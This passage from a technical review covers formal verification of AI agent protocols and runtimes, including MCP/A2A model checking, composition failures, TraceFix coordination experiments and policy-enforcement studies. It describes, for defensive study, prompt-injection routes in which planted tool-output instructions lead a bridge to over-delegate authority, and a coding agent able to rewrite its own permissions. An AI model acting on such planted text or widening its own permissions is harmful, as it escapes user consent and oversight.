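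To find requirements that would prevent this, Doshi and colleagues adapted System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that safety engineers use for aircraft and self-driving vehicles. The analyst lists everyone the system affects and what each of them values, then turns each value into a possible loss. For the calendar agent, the losses include a leak of private information, because the user values privacy, and a late update, because colleagues value prompt notice. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could cause each loss. This analysis produced the requirements that the agent leave private information out of its emails unless the user authorises sharing it, and that it promptly notify everyone attending an event that it changes.

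The procedure gives the engineer a systematic way to look for missing invariants. But a checker can't test words like "private" and "promptly", so Doshi and colleagues made both requirements more exact. They turned the privacy requirement into a data-flow rule that no email may contain data that is private with respect to its recipient. An event's details are private with respect to anyone not attending it, and anything derived from private data is at least as private. They turned the promptness requirement into an ordering rule that one email to each attendee must directly follow every change.

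The runtime needs labels to enforce the first rule. MCP has only a few optional hints about what a tool does, and clients are advised not to trust them. Doshi and colleagues would require every server to label what each tool can do, how confidential its data is, and whether its output is verified or untrusted. The runtime could then block any flow of private data to a tool that writes to the outside world, and prompt the user when a label is "unsure". They think this would also reduce the number of confirmation prompts, which people learn to click through.

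The Alloy model describes the agent's steps, its tools and the labelled messages between them. Without the policies, the analyzer quickly found runs in which private data reached an external email, but it found none within its bound once the policies were added. With the policies in place, it still found runs in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants without a leak, so the policies had not simply stopped the agent from sending email.

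The paper is a feasibility demonstration. It is five pages long, its agent has three tools, and it leaves the component that would intercept real tool calls to future work. The result is also close to what the policies assume, since a model that keeps private data out of emails will not leak it by email. A harder test would look for routes that the policies do not mention. For example, the rule restricts only emails, so the agent could write the reason for the change in the description of the work meeting, where the colleague would read it. An invariant about what each person can see would cover both routes.

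Two policies can also conflict. Doshi and colleagues suggest, as one conservative option, forbidding any email after the agent has listed events. But the agent has to list events to find a clash, and the second rule requires an email after every change. An agent under both policies could never reschedule a meeting it had looked up. The engineer would notice this when searching for a successful run in Alloy and finding none.

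The checks work only if the labels are correct. If a server labels the medical appointment "public", the email passes every check. Doshi and colleagues expect companies to trust the labels on their own tools, and suggest approved vendors or certification for third-party tools.

### A catalogue of properties for the whole runtime

Allegrini and colleagues studied a much larger system than the calendar agent, but did not run a model checker. They wrote 30 properties in temporal logic, which adds ideas such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Sixteen apply to the host agent and 14 to the life cycle of a sub-task, from its creation to its completion, failure or cancellation. For example, every user request must eventually receive a response, and the runtime must validate a tool or agent before calling it.

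The case study by Allegrini and colleagues discusses which properties would counter which attacks, assuming a validation component that works correctly. Although its title includes "verification", they leave the checking to future work, in which they plan to derive formal models from code automatically.

Running a checker would have been worthwhile, because some of the properties conflict. Take their financial planner, where the risk calculation needs the market data. Three of the properties are:

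- The host agent eventually responds to every request.
- A sub-task starts only after every sub-task it depends on has completed.
- The host agent responds only after every sub-task has started.

The life cycle allows a sub-task to end in a permanent error. If the data-gathering sub-task ends that way, the risk calculation can never start, so the host agent might not respond, which breaks the first property. The host agent could avoid this by making a new plan without the failed step, but none of the properties covers replanning. A model with two sub-tasks is enough to show the problem.

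Also, none of the catalogue's 30 properties refers to the permissions of whoever made the request. If an agent without access to a tool passes the job to one that has it, the call still satisfies the property about validation, because the second agent has been validated. A team using the catalogue would need to add an invariant for this, like the one for the booking agent.

### From protocol text to a replayed counterexample

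*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is probably the largest formal study of agent protocols so far. Its system, AgentThread, turns the documents that define a protocol into TLA+ models, checks them with TLC, and tries the resulting counterexamples on real software. It examines public standards that many teams share, whereas TraceFix repairs the coordination plan for one group of agents.

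The analysis covered five protocols, including MCP and A2A. Of the other three, the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) lets agents prove their identities and exchange encrypted messages, the Agent Communication Protocol deals with the life cycle of agents, and the Agent Client Protocol connects code editors to coding agents.

A person first collects the specification, its schemas, the examples and the reference code. Software then helps extract every clause that affects safety or authority. Each clause becomes a record that links to its source and states which party it applies to and how strong it is. The strength labels are the standard terms "must" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for an option, and AgentThread adds "not specified" for points with no rule. For MCP, this produced 37 clauses. A clause with two reasonable readings is marked as ambiguous, and the formal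 model later allows both.

The next records describe steps and properties. A step record lists the actor, the conditions for acting, and the resulting changes. A compiler can translate these fields into TLA+ almost mechanically, because the conditions become the unprimed lines of an action and the changes become the primed ones. Each step record also labels its step as something the protocol allows, an event such as a credential expiring, or an act by an attacker, so a reader can see from a counterexample whether the failure needed an attacker.

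AgentThread rejects a record if its source text doesn't exist or its fields are badly formed. These tests catch invented clauses, but not records that misstate the meaning of a real clause.

AgentThread runs TLC separately for each invariant, so that one violation can't hide another. The bounds are small, with three sessions, three tools and up to eight messages in the MCP model, and four agents, three capabilities and up to eight messages in the A2A model. No run has more than 12 operations. Zheng and colleagues argue that more tools or agents would mostly repeat the same patterns. The bounds don't weaken any counterexample that TLC found, but a pass covers only runs within them, and some of the bugs that Cheng and colleagues found needed longer runs.

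Where possible, AgentThread then replays the counterexample. For each protocol, a programmer writes an adapter that turns each step of the formal model into a call to the protocol's software development kit (SDK), the library for building on the protocol. The adapter runs the steps in order and tests the invariant after each one. Some failures are omissions, such as the lack of a function to cancel a credential, and for these the researchers inspected the source code. Of the 80 tests they ran, 64 covered SDKs, 7 covered official MCP servers, and 9 covered combinations of protocols.

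### Two failures within a single protocol

AgentThread applied 11 checks to each of the five protocols, for a total of 55 results. Ten were passes, ten were "not applicable", and the other 35 were specification-level findings. Implementation tests confirmed 12 of these findings.

One finding concerns an MCP credential that outlives its session. A client opens a session, obtains a credential, and closes the session, but the credential stays valid. No attacker is involved. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, an earlier paper on the same work, give the invariant, which in the notation used for the pairing design is:

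```
\A s \in Sessions :
    sessionState[s] = "CLOSED" => credentials[s] = "REVOKED"
```

The arrow `=>` means "implies", so every closed session must have a revoked credential. MCP recommended limits on how long a credential lasts but did not require them. The flaw resembles the one that left the ticket valid after the Owner had withdrawn the permission.

Zheng and colleagues analysed the November 2025 version of MCP, which still had sessions. The July 2026 version has none, so the invariant no longer applies. A credential must still stop being valid at some point, and the team now has to choose the event that ends it, such as the completion of the user's task. Model Context Protocol (2026) now forbids clients to reuse a credential with a different authorisation server, but this rule doesn't limit how long the credential lasts.

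Removing sessions could have created a new boundary flaw. An earlier experimental feature let a client ask a server for a list of running tasks. According to the Model Context Protocol's announcement of the new version (2026), the maintainers dropped this request because servers could not limit the list safely without sessions. A formal model of the old version would need the same change, or it would keep checking a request that no longer exists.

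The second finding concerns delegation in A2A. One agent delegates a capability to another, and an attacker's step then passes it on beyond the second agent's original grant. A2A sets no limit on delegation, so nothing in the formal model prevents this. The invariant in AgentRFC is, in slightly shortened form:

```
\A a, b \in Agents :
    a # b => delegation[a][b] \subseteq originalCaps[a]
```

This invariant requires that whatever agent `a` delegates to a different agent `b` be contained in what `a` originally had. The repaired pairing design has a similar rule, under which an approver could grant only what it held. But if `originalCaps` records only what each agent had at the start, as its name suggests, the invariant is stricter because an agent may not pass on anything it acquired later. In the repaired pairing design, B can receive "pair" and then grant it to someone else, which would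 violate this invariant. Some teams will want the stricter rule, but others rely on agents that receive capabilities and delegate them to further agents. Teams should decide which rule they want before they count violations.

### Which failures break a protocol's own rules

The number 35 is easy to misread because Zheng and colleagues wrote many of the invariants themselves rather than taking them from the protocols. They say so and classify each failure by how strongly the protocol text supports the invariant. They count a failure as non-conformance only if it breaks a "must" requirement in a specification. The following examples are from MCP and A2A.

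| Requirement | Protocol | Strength in the specification | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers sanitise what their tools return | MCP | Must | Non-conformance |
| The user consents to tool use | MCP | Should | Recommendation gap |
| Servers log security events | MCP | Should | Recommendation gap |
| Tools prove the capabilities they declare | MCP | No rule | Design gap |
| Delegation stays within the original grant | A2A | No rule | Design gap |
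| Credentials end when they are no longer needed | A2A | No rule | Design gap |

The first row is the only failure that Zheng and colleagues describe as direct non-conformance. MCP requires servers to sanitise tool output, but the official SDK passed on five instructions planted in test data unchanged. In tests of three official servers, every planted instruction also passed through, so the finding holds even if the rule does not cover the SDK, which is only a library for building servers.

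It is less clear what a compliant server would do. A server that fetches web pages is supposed to return their text, which includes any planted instructions. Doshi and colleagues point out that filters catch some problems but provide no guarantees. MCP may therefore contain a requirement that no server can fully meet. If so, a runtime should treat all tool output as untrusted rather than rely on servers to meet the requirement.

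Another MCP failure turned out to be a false alarm for some users. The formal model allowed unsafe session handling, but the SDK's web transport, which the model had left out, prevented it. AgentThread has separate categories for errors that come from the formal model itself and errors that come from ambiguous text, but its result tables do not show how many counterexamples fell into each.

A missing rule in a protocol may be deliberate. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes MCP as specifying how messages are transported and formatted, while intentionally leaving their meaning mostly unspecified. This keeps the protocol simple and easy to adopt. Such a gap is arguably a limit on MCP's scope rather than a flaw. The distinction matters less to someone building a runtime, because the missing control still has to be implemented somewhere.

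Some of the invariants are also very demanding. AgentRFC's logging invariant requires at least as many log entries as messages in every reachable state, so a protocol that merely recommends logging fails at the first unlogged message. Unsurprisingly, all five protocols failed this check. Zheng and colleagues mention two gaps that all five share, in logging and credential handling, but their results matrix shows two more, in user consent and secure behaviour after errors.

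For the individual protocols, TLC checked 35 invariants and found 24 violated. The paper's 35 findings are a different set that happens to be the same size. At least 11 of these findings seem to rest on a gap in the text, without a counterexample.

The tables also differ on how many findings the tests confirmed. The results matrix marks every ANP and Agent Client Protocol failure as a finding about the specification only, but the table of implementation tests lists two ANP failures and six Agent Client Protocol failures as present in both the specification and the software. The matrix marks one of those six checks as not applicable. Leaving that check out, the second table raises the number of findings supported by tests from 12 to 19 of the 35.

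AgentRFC appeared in March 2026, three months before AgentThread, and reported 33 violations. Its two authors are the first two authors of AgentThread, and both papers use the same method and the same grid of 55 cells. AgentRFC had 42 tests and left fuller results to a "complete version". It is best treated as an earlier version of AgentThread, and adding its 33 violations to AgentThread's 35 would count most of them twice.

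The two versions disagree about ANP. Zheng and Zhang call it the least mature of the protocols and use it as their example of vague specification. In the later paper, it has the strongest built-in security mechanisms. The two versions also expand the abbreviation differently, as "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and "Agent Network Protocol", so they may be based on different documents. How a protocol is judged depends heavily on which texts the researchers collected.

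An independent team should repeat the analysis before anyone relies on the exact counts. Limited evidence is a common problem in research on verifying agents. For seven of the nine main claims in their review, Dantas and colleagues gave the evidence the lowest grade of certainty, and each claim rested on only one or two studies.

The design gaps can still cause harm. Zheng and colleagues consider a failure in the Agent Client Protocol the most severe within a single protocol. The protocol does not restrict where a coding agent can write files, and asking the user's permission is optional. If the runtime keeps its permission table in an ordinary file, the agent could rewrite its own permissions. The protocol has no rule against this, so the failure is not a violation, but an engineer still has to prevent it.

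### Failures that appear when protocols are joined

A composition failure is a violation that appears only when two protocols or components are joined. The software that joins them, often called a bridge, is usually part of the agent runtime. Zheng and colleagues looked for such failures by combining the steps of two protocols in one formal model and adding the steps a bridge takes to carry data between them. They also gave the bridge a fixed list of rights, such as reading a file or adding text to the agent's context, so a counterexample includes the right that made the failure possible.

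Their main example joins MCP and A2A. Suppose an assistant reads a web page through an MCP tool, and the runtime uses the text to decide what to ask of a booking agent over A2A. The failure has this structure:

1. The tool returns text that contains an instruction from an attacker.
2. The bridge accepts the text as a basis for delegating work.
3. The bridge gives the other agent more authority than its original grant.
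4. Neither protocol's log has a complete record, because the bridge is outside both.

The invariant that fails connects the source of the text to how much authority the agent delegates, so checking it requires a single model of both MCP and A2A. Checking MCP alone shows that untrusted text can reach the agent, but MCP has no delegation, while checking A2A alone shows that delegation has no limit but not where the instruction came from. Akhawe and colleagues found the same problem with redirects in browsers.

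Zheng and colleagues built eight joined models and used TLC to check 43 security obligations in them, finding counterexamples to 30. The bounds in this table apply in addition to the general limit of 12 operations.

| Protocols joined | Obligations | Counterexamples | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | 2 sessions, 3 agents, 3 capabilities, 8 messages |
| MCP and a second MCP server | 7 | 5 | 8 messages |
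| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | 6 messages |
| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | 3 agents, 3 capabilities, 6 messages |
| A2A and a second A2A network | 4 | 2 | 3 agents, 3 capabilities, 6 messages |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | 10 operations |
| ANP and MCP | 4 | 3 | 8 operations |
| ANP and A2A | 4 | 3 | 8 operations |

Several kinds of failure recur. When one MCP server passes requests to another, the host trusts a second server that is not visible to it. When two protocols have different consent rules, an action that needs the user's agreement under one can go through the other without it. ANP can prove who sent a message, but not that the content is safe or that the sender is allowed to delegate the task.

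Thirty of the 43 obligations failed, but 12 of the 43 are positive controls, which check, for instance, that the bridge doesn't invent credentials or hide records of delegation. The other 31 test whether joining the protocols opens a route for an attack. If all 12 controls passed, as one would expect, 30 of these 31 failed. AgentRFC had a similar result, with violations of 20 out of 21 invariants.

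A rate this close to 100 percent is weak evidence about which combinations are more dangerous. None of the protocols has rules for a bridge, so when an attacker can influence a tool's output, the model usually contains nothing to stop the consequences. The individual routes are more useful than the total because an engineer can use each one to find a missing control.

Zheng and colleagues tested running software for only two combinations, chained MCP servers and MCP with the Agent Client Protocol, because they had no production bridge for the others. Their example with MCP and A2A therefore shows what can go wrong in a modelled bridge, and a real one might include a control that the model lacks. They also examined only pairs, because three protocols at once would have made the search much larger and the source of each failure harder to identify.

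### Payments and a stronger kind of check

The same sort of failure occurs when agents spend money. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, examined four protocols that let an agent buy things for a user. The user may authorise a purchase before the seller or the terms are fixed. Even if every later step is valid by itself, the purchase can still differ from what the user authorised.

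The analysis used Tamarin, a prover for security protocols that covers any number of simultaneous sessions. This suits a property such as "one credential pays only once", because a violation might require several purchases at the same time. Like the check of the pairing design, the analysis makes no assumption about why an agent misbehaves. The agent may choose the wrong service, repeat a request or change the details, either because of an attack or by its own mistake.

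Most of their properties require every effect to have an earlier event that justifies it. For example, the delivery of a service requires a completed payment for that service. This form suits agent permissions in general, including the invariant for the booking agent's calendar changes.

Jiang and colleagues took three precautions that make their results easier to trust than a bare count of violations. They based each property on the protocol's own documents and finalized it before running the prover. They confirmed that the payment or delivery in question could happen at all. After finding a violation, they added the smallest missing rule and proved the property for the repaired model. Zheng and colleagues report no repairs of this kind, so their counterexamples show that a control is missing but not which control would be enough.

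The analysis covered 86 cases. Forty-six reproduced known problems or calibrated the method, and 40 were new inconsistencies in the specifications. Jiang and colleagues validated ten representative ones outside the prover, some by running the software and others by tracing its behaviour through the code or data formats. The known cases are a useful control because a method that missed them would not be credible on the new ones.

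### Who has to prevent a composition failure

When a flaw lies within one protocol, it is clear whom to report it to, such as the specification's author or the SDK's maintainer. When a failure comes from composition, it is often unclear who should act. If text from a web page leads an agent to misuse a file tool, the web tool's author can reasonably reply that the tool fetched the page correctly, and the file tool's author can reply that the tool opened the file the agent requested.

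Zheng and colleagues recorded who is responsible for each control in four of the protocols, leaving out the Agent Communication Protocol because its project had been archived. They found 32 gaps. In 18, the specification assigns the control to someone, but the SDK has no mechanism for it. Apart from basic checks on message format and session handling, the only control they found to be both assigned and enforced was ANP's identity verification. They found no protocol that assigns responsibility for a bridge.

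This last claim is slightly too strong for MCP, because the host application has a general duty to enforce consent and keep servers apart. However, the architecture document does not give specific rules for carrying out that duty, such as whether text from one server may lead to an action on another, so the host's developer has to write them.

The July 2026 version also deprecates MCP's own logging feature in favor of OpenTelemetry, a general standard for monitoring software. It documents how to attach a tracking identifier to each request, so that one record can follow a call from the host through several servers. This could supply the audit trail missing from the joined models, but only if every bridge passes the identifier on. An engineer can write that condition as an invariant of the bridge.

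The developers of an agent runtime are well placed to do this because they usually write the bridge themselves. A model with one tool, two agents and the steps that carry data between them is enough to express the failure in Zheng and colleagues' main example, so developers don't need a complete model of MCP or A2A. The invariant would be that no delegation exceeds what the user's request justifies, whatever text the tool returns.

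Protocol designers could also publish a formal model with the specification, as *Pramana* (2026) does for its protocol for verifying the claims that agents make to one another. Its TLA+ specification has four kinds of step: making a claim, verifying it, suppressing it and showing it to the user. TLC checked five invariants in three small models with 38,563 states in total and found no violations. The models limit the audit trail to six entries, so the search covers only short histories. The designers also chose the invariants themselves. But anyone who connects Pramana to another protocol can start from the published model and add the steps of their bridge.

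## An experiment on agents run with and without a checked design

Zheng and colleagues found flaws in protocol designs and replayed some of them on real software, but they did not measure whether repairing a design helps agents do better. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for coordination, meaning how agents working at the same time share resources and wait for one another. None of their rules concern permissions, but their experiment is still the closest thing to a controlled test of whether checking a design first changes what agents do.

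### From a task description to a checked design

TraceFix starts from a task description in plain English. In one task, seven agents write a long survey paper. Four of them research subtopics, and the others are a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, first lists the participants, locks and channels. A lock lets only one agent at a time use something, such as a database. A channel carries messages in one direction, and the list states which kinds of message are allowed. Ordinary software rejects the list if it doesn't make sense, for instance if a channel leads to an agent that doesn't exist.

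The language model then writes each agent's steps in PlusCal. Where an agent will have to make a judgement, such as whether to accept a chapter, the PlusCal contains an "either/or", and TLC explores both branches. TLC checks that two agents never hold the same lock at the same time, that the agents never deadlock, that no agent finishes while holding a lock, and that no message is left unread at the end. If a check fails, the language model receives the counterexample and edits the steps, and TLC runs again.

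Once the design passes, software copies each agent's PlusCal steps word for word into its prompt. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that isn't on the original list. Designing a task this way took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average.

The experiment used 16 scenarios at three levels of difficulty, for a total of 48 tasks. The first draft passed in 30 of them (62.5 percent), including 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. The other 18 each passed within four repairs. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 responded to deadlocks, five to TLC running out of time, three to syntax errors and one to an unread message. All nine tasks that used only locks passed at the first attempt, because the language model used the standard remedy of taking locks in a fixed order. Messages caused the difficulties, especially when an agent might have to repeat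 a step.

In the first draft of the survey paper's design, the data analyst made figures for each researcher once and then stopped. If the reviewer asked the fourth researcher for changes, the researcher would send new data and wait for new figures, but the analyst would already have finished. The reviewer would be waiting for the researcher and the editor for the reviewer, so none of the three could continue. TLC's counterexample had 97 steps. In the repaired design, the analyst keeps taking requests, in any order, until every researcher is done. The reviewer had a similar fault and needed a similar repair. TLC then searched 7.7 million states and found no violation.

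### Four ways of running the agents

Xia and colleagues ran all 48 tasks under four runtimes, using two small OpenAI models, gpt-5-mini and gpt-5-nano, as the agents. They injected zero, one or two tool-call failures per run and ran every combination three times, for a total of 3,456 runs. The table gives the results for gpt-5-mini. A run is "stuck" if it ends in deadlock or in livelock, where agents keep acting without making progress.

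| Runtime | How the agents coordinate | Average objectives met | Runs meeting all objectives | Runs stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | Checked steps in the prompt, with a monitor that rejects unlisted operations | 89.4% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Prompt only | The same prompts and tools, without the monitor's list | 86.2% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator | Software handles every lock and message for the agents | 78.4% | 44.7% | 4.5% |
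| Chat only | A shared chat room, without locks or channels | 75.0% | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The chat-only agents had neither a checked design nor any locks, so the gap between the first row and the last doesn't measure the benefit of model checking alone. Sixty-one percent of their tool calls ran into a resource that another agent was using, and locks alone might have prevented much of that. The other three runtimes all used the checked design, so comparing them shows the effect of different kinds of enforcement.

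In another of the paper's headline results, replacing gpt-5-mini with gpt-5-nano lowered average completion by about 15 points in the monitored and mediator runtimes and by 30 to 36 points in the prompt-only and chat-only runtimes. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol with preventing half the loss. But the prompt-only agents also had that protocol in their prompts, so here too the smaller loss is probably due to enforcement.

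### What strict enforcement costs

The mediator had about half as many stuck runs as the monitor and fewer conflicts over resources. Neither runtime let an agent break a lock. But agents met every objective in only 44.7 percent of runs with the mediator, compared with 81.5 percent with the monitor. When a tool failed unexpectedly, a monitored agent could try something else, while the mediator could not adapt and often left the last few objectives unfinished. On the project's web page, Xia and colleagues describe the monitored runtime as matching or beating the others on all metrics, although its rate of stuck runs was higher than the mediator's.

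A similar trade-off appears when the enforcement is meant to stop attacks. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, had a language model write a safety policy as a program, which then examined each action an agent proposed. They tried several responses to a forbidden action, on a benchmark that includes attacks such as planted instructions:

| Response to a forbidden action | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
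|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

The last row suggests that much of the performance lost when actions are refused comes from leaving the agent without a way forward, and that a runtime can refuse an action firmly if it also gives the agent the reason. Nobody has tried this with TraceFix's mediator, but the explanation for its unfinished tasks supports the same conclusion.

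### The paired comparison

The best evidence that checking itself helps comes from a smaller experiment. Xia and colleagues ran 15 tasks with two designs each, one that had passed TLC and one that had failed. They ran each design nine times, for a total of 270 runs, all on the monitored runtime.

Stuck runs fell from 42 of 135 (31.1 percent) to 19 (14.1 percent), and average completion rose from 72.6 to 82.1 percent. The difference was smallest when no tool calls failed, which fits the explanation, since many of the repairs concern what happens when an agent retries.

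The experiment provides causal evidence, because the agents, tools and monitor were the same and only the design changed. But it had no condition in which the language model reviewed its draft again without seeing a counterexample, so some of the improvement might have come from reviewing the draft again. The industrial reports on TLA+ leave the same question open.

The 17-percentage-point reduction in stuck runs also applies only to tasks whose first design failed the check. A task whose first draft passed has no failed version to compare, so the 15 tasks presumably come from the 18 that needed repair. The check changed nothing for the other 30. If all 18 improved as much as the 15 did, the average reduction over the whole benchmark would be about 6 percentage points.

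The nine runs of each task are also not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 15 than to 270. Small gains in this field can easily be noise. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) reports that a system for sharing records of failed attempts between agents had no detectable effect compared with having no such system. The 17-point drop is probably too large to be noise, but its exact size is uncertain.

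In the paper's case study, several developers share a code repository and a build server with an agent called the CI runner, which tests their changes. In the failed design, a developer locks the repository and then asks for the build server, while the CI runner locks the build server and then asks for the repository. If each takes its first lock before the other has finished, both wait forever. In the repaired design, neither needs the other's lock. Xia and colleagues present this task as representative of the deadlocks, but the case study is weaker than it looks because the circular wait, though possible, never occurred in the nine runs with the failed design. Completion in those runs did fall, to 79.2 percent with one tool failure and 70.8 percent with two, while the repaired design stayed at 100 percent. The failed design also had a reviewer who left too early, which may explain the unfinished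 work.

### Why checked designs still got stuck

TLC had found that the repaired designs could not deadlock within the bounds it checked, but 14.1 percent of the runs that used them got stuck. Livelock may account for some of these, because TLC did not check for it. The larger reason is that the agents didn't always follow their steps. The monitor checks that each message or lock is on the list, but not the order in which an agent uses them, so an agent can take two permitted locks in the wrong order and bring back the circular wait.

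In the pairing design, the formal model let an agent take any step the runtime permitted, so the result held however the agent behaved. TraceFix's formal model assumes that each agent follows its own PlusCal program, apart from the marked choices. The runtime only instructs the agent to do so. Xia and colleagues suggest having the monitor track each agent's place in its program, which would close most of this gap but might also bring back some of the mediator's rigidity.

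Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, built the protection into the runtime. He modelled errors that arise when agents share data, including one in which an agent's work depends on a plan that a supervising agent later withdraws. In 120 live sessions where the supervisor withdrew a plan, his runtime prevented the error every time. Another of his runtimes, which locks shared data while an agent works, used up to 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) as an unguarded one.

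Some of TraceFix's designs may also have passed because they had become too simple. When TLC ran out of time, the repair often allowed fewer waiting messages or removed some of the retries from the model. Xia and colleagues found that a verified design had mixed benefits on such tasks, and no benefit on one of them. They report that TLC finished in under a minute for every task. But in a separate test of five hard tasks, TLC ran out of time on one after five minutes, even with the default limit of three waiting messages per channel. That task's design apparently passed the main test only with a lower limit or a simpler model.

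The researchers wrote the 48 tasks themselves, and one language model designed every protocol, so the pass rates may not hold for other tasks or models. Many jobs also don't need this kind of coordination. A single agent doing the same tasks took about three times as long, but it cost 10 cents per run instead of 19 and didn't have to wait for other agents.

### What a test of permission rules would have to measure

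Nobody seems to have compared the same agents under a permissions design that passed a model checker and one that failed. The closest experiment is in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which used a language model to turn a company's written policy into rules that allow or block each tool call, then ran simple automatic checks on the rules. One draft rule required an agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no customer could ever have been served. With all the checks turned off, 8 of the 14 rules for an airline and 3 of the 5 for a shop could never have worked.

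Yu and colleagues also measured what agents did with and without one of the checks, in a simulated Slack workspace where people exchange messages in channels. Some draft rules tested the "recipient" of an action, but the tools they applied to had no field with that name, so the rules never blocked anything. A Cedar "forbid" rule that fails with an error also blocks nothing. When a draft rule had this defect, the check replaced it with a broader one that blocks any action whose target the user hasn't named.

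The repair was the only difference between the two sets of rules. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none. But with no attack present, agents completed only 14.3 percent of tasks, down from 57.1 percent, because ordinary Slack work often involves a channel or link that the agent finds by reading.

NOMOS checks the names in a rule against the names in a tool's description, but does not search through sequences of steps. Yu and colleagues point out that two rules can each pass these checks and still block each other's tools, so neither rule can ever be satisfied. A model checker could find such conflicts.

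Other experiments on agent policies don't isolate the effect of checking the design. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a system that enforces policies on agents, but assumes that the policy is right. Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, which could have isolated the effect of formal verification. But the earlier stages had already reduced successful attacks to zero, so the benchmark couldn't show whether verification stops attacks that those stages miss.

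A proper test would keep the runtime and its enforcement the same and compare three versions of each permission design: the first draft, the draft repaired using counterexamples, and the draft after an equal amount of ordinary review. It should include delegation and the withdrawal of permissions, where the order of events matters most.

The main measure is the number of unauthorised actions that actually run. Someone has to define these independently of the design, since an agent that follows the design can hardly break rules taken from it. Yu and colleagues used a separate, hand-written set of rules, but the violation rate still depended on how they read the policy. For the airline, 66.3 percent of the changes that unguarded agents made were violations if every change needs its own "yes" from the customer, but only 36.8 percent were if one "yes" can cover several.

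The experiment should also measure useful work, preferably in the same measure as safety. Yu and colleagues report "safe completion", the share of runs that finish the task without a violation. For the shop, their rules left ordinary completion about the same (52.4 percent without them and 50.2 percent with them) but raised safe completion from 41.0 to 47.8 percent, at least on the stricter reading of "yes". Faulty rules may block legitimate work more often than they allow too much. *Agenra* (2026) describes a checker for agent permissions and a trial on 67 deliberately altered policies. Five allowed too much, 22 blocked legitimate work, and two did both.

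Ordinary runs are a poor way to judge how dangerous a permission flaw is. Deadlocks happen by accident, so repeating a task gives a fair estimate of how often they occur, but a permission flaw may do no harm in a thousand runs and then matter a great deal once an attacker looks for it. So the testers would need to make agents attempt the steps in the counterexample. They should also record attempts separately from successes, so that an agent that happens to ignore an attack doesn't make a faulty design look safe.

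## Benchmarks and field trials of language models that write formal models

In TraceFix, a language model wrote the designs that TLC checked, and 30 of its 48 first drafts passed. Results in other studies range from near-total failure to finding hundreds of real bugs, partly because researchers have measured two different tasks. In one, the language model writes a formal model from a prose description, which is usually all a team has before an agent runtime exists. In the other, it writes the formal model from existing code, and running the program can then show where the model is wrong.

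### From prose to TLA+

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test using prose descriptions. It collects TLA+ files from 13 public repositories, including 403 that TLC can check without changes. Each of these 403 has a short configuration file that sets the formal model's constants and names the properties to check. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions, and reviewers judged 83 percent of a sample fully faithful to the original files.

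The language model under test receives only the description and writes a TLA+ specification from it. A parser checks the specification's grammar, and TLC then runs it with the original configuration. An answer counts as correct if TLC searches every reachable state and reports no error.

The published scores come from 100 of the 403 files. Bisharat and colleagues left out the files that don't describe a system, along with 46 that have only one reachable state, since any language model would pass those. Each language model had one attempt per description.

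| Language model | Valid grammar | Correct | Correct when given the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | 16% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 29% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 0% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7% | 1% | 3% |

For the last column, the prompt also listed the names of the constants and properties in the configuration. One answer described a 12-hour clock correctly but failed because its names did not match the configuration. It declared the range 1 to 12 as a constant called `Hrs`, to which the configuration gives no value, and it called the complete formula `Spec`, while the configuration uses `HC`. The description never mentions `HC`, so a language model could only guess that name or remember it from the published file.

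A team designing an agent runtime would write its own configuration, so 26 percent is the fairer figure for its purposes. Name mismatches made up 61 of Claude Opus 4.5's 84 failures, but supplying the names raised its score by only ten tasks, so many of the mismatched files probably had other faults as well.

The three strongest language models together were correct on 25 percent of the basic tasks and 2 percent of the harder ones. The pairing design is about as short as a typical basic file, but it would probably count as intermediate because it has several parties and an invariant that covers all of them.

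An answer can also pass the test without checking anything important, because the configuration only names a property and the language model under test writes its definition. Of the 30 correct answers from the three strongest language models, nine never left their starting state, and another nine checked only that variables held the right type of value. Without these 18, the combined score falls from 10 to 4 percent.

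Bisharat and colleagues also report a figure of 1.7 percent from a test that replaces each invariant with `TRUE` and counts an answer as correct only if TLC then fails. This figure is hard to interpret because a formal model that satisfied its original invariant can't violate `TRUE`, so TLC can fail only if the formal model also uses the replaced definition elsewhere, for example to set the starting values.

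*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by much the same team, evaluated 30 language models on 26 test tasks, using the comments in each TLA+ file as the description. Twenty-five of the models had open weights, including versions of DeepSeek-R1, Llama and Qwen. The other five were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

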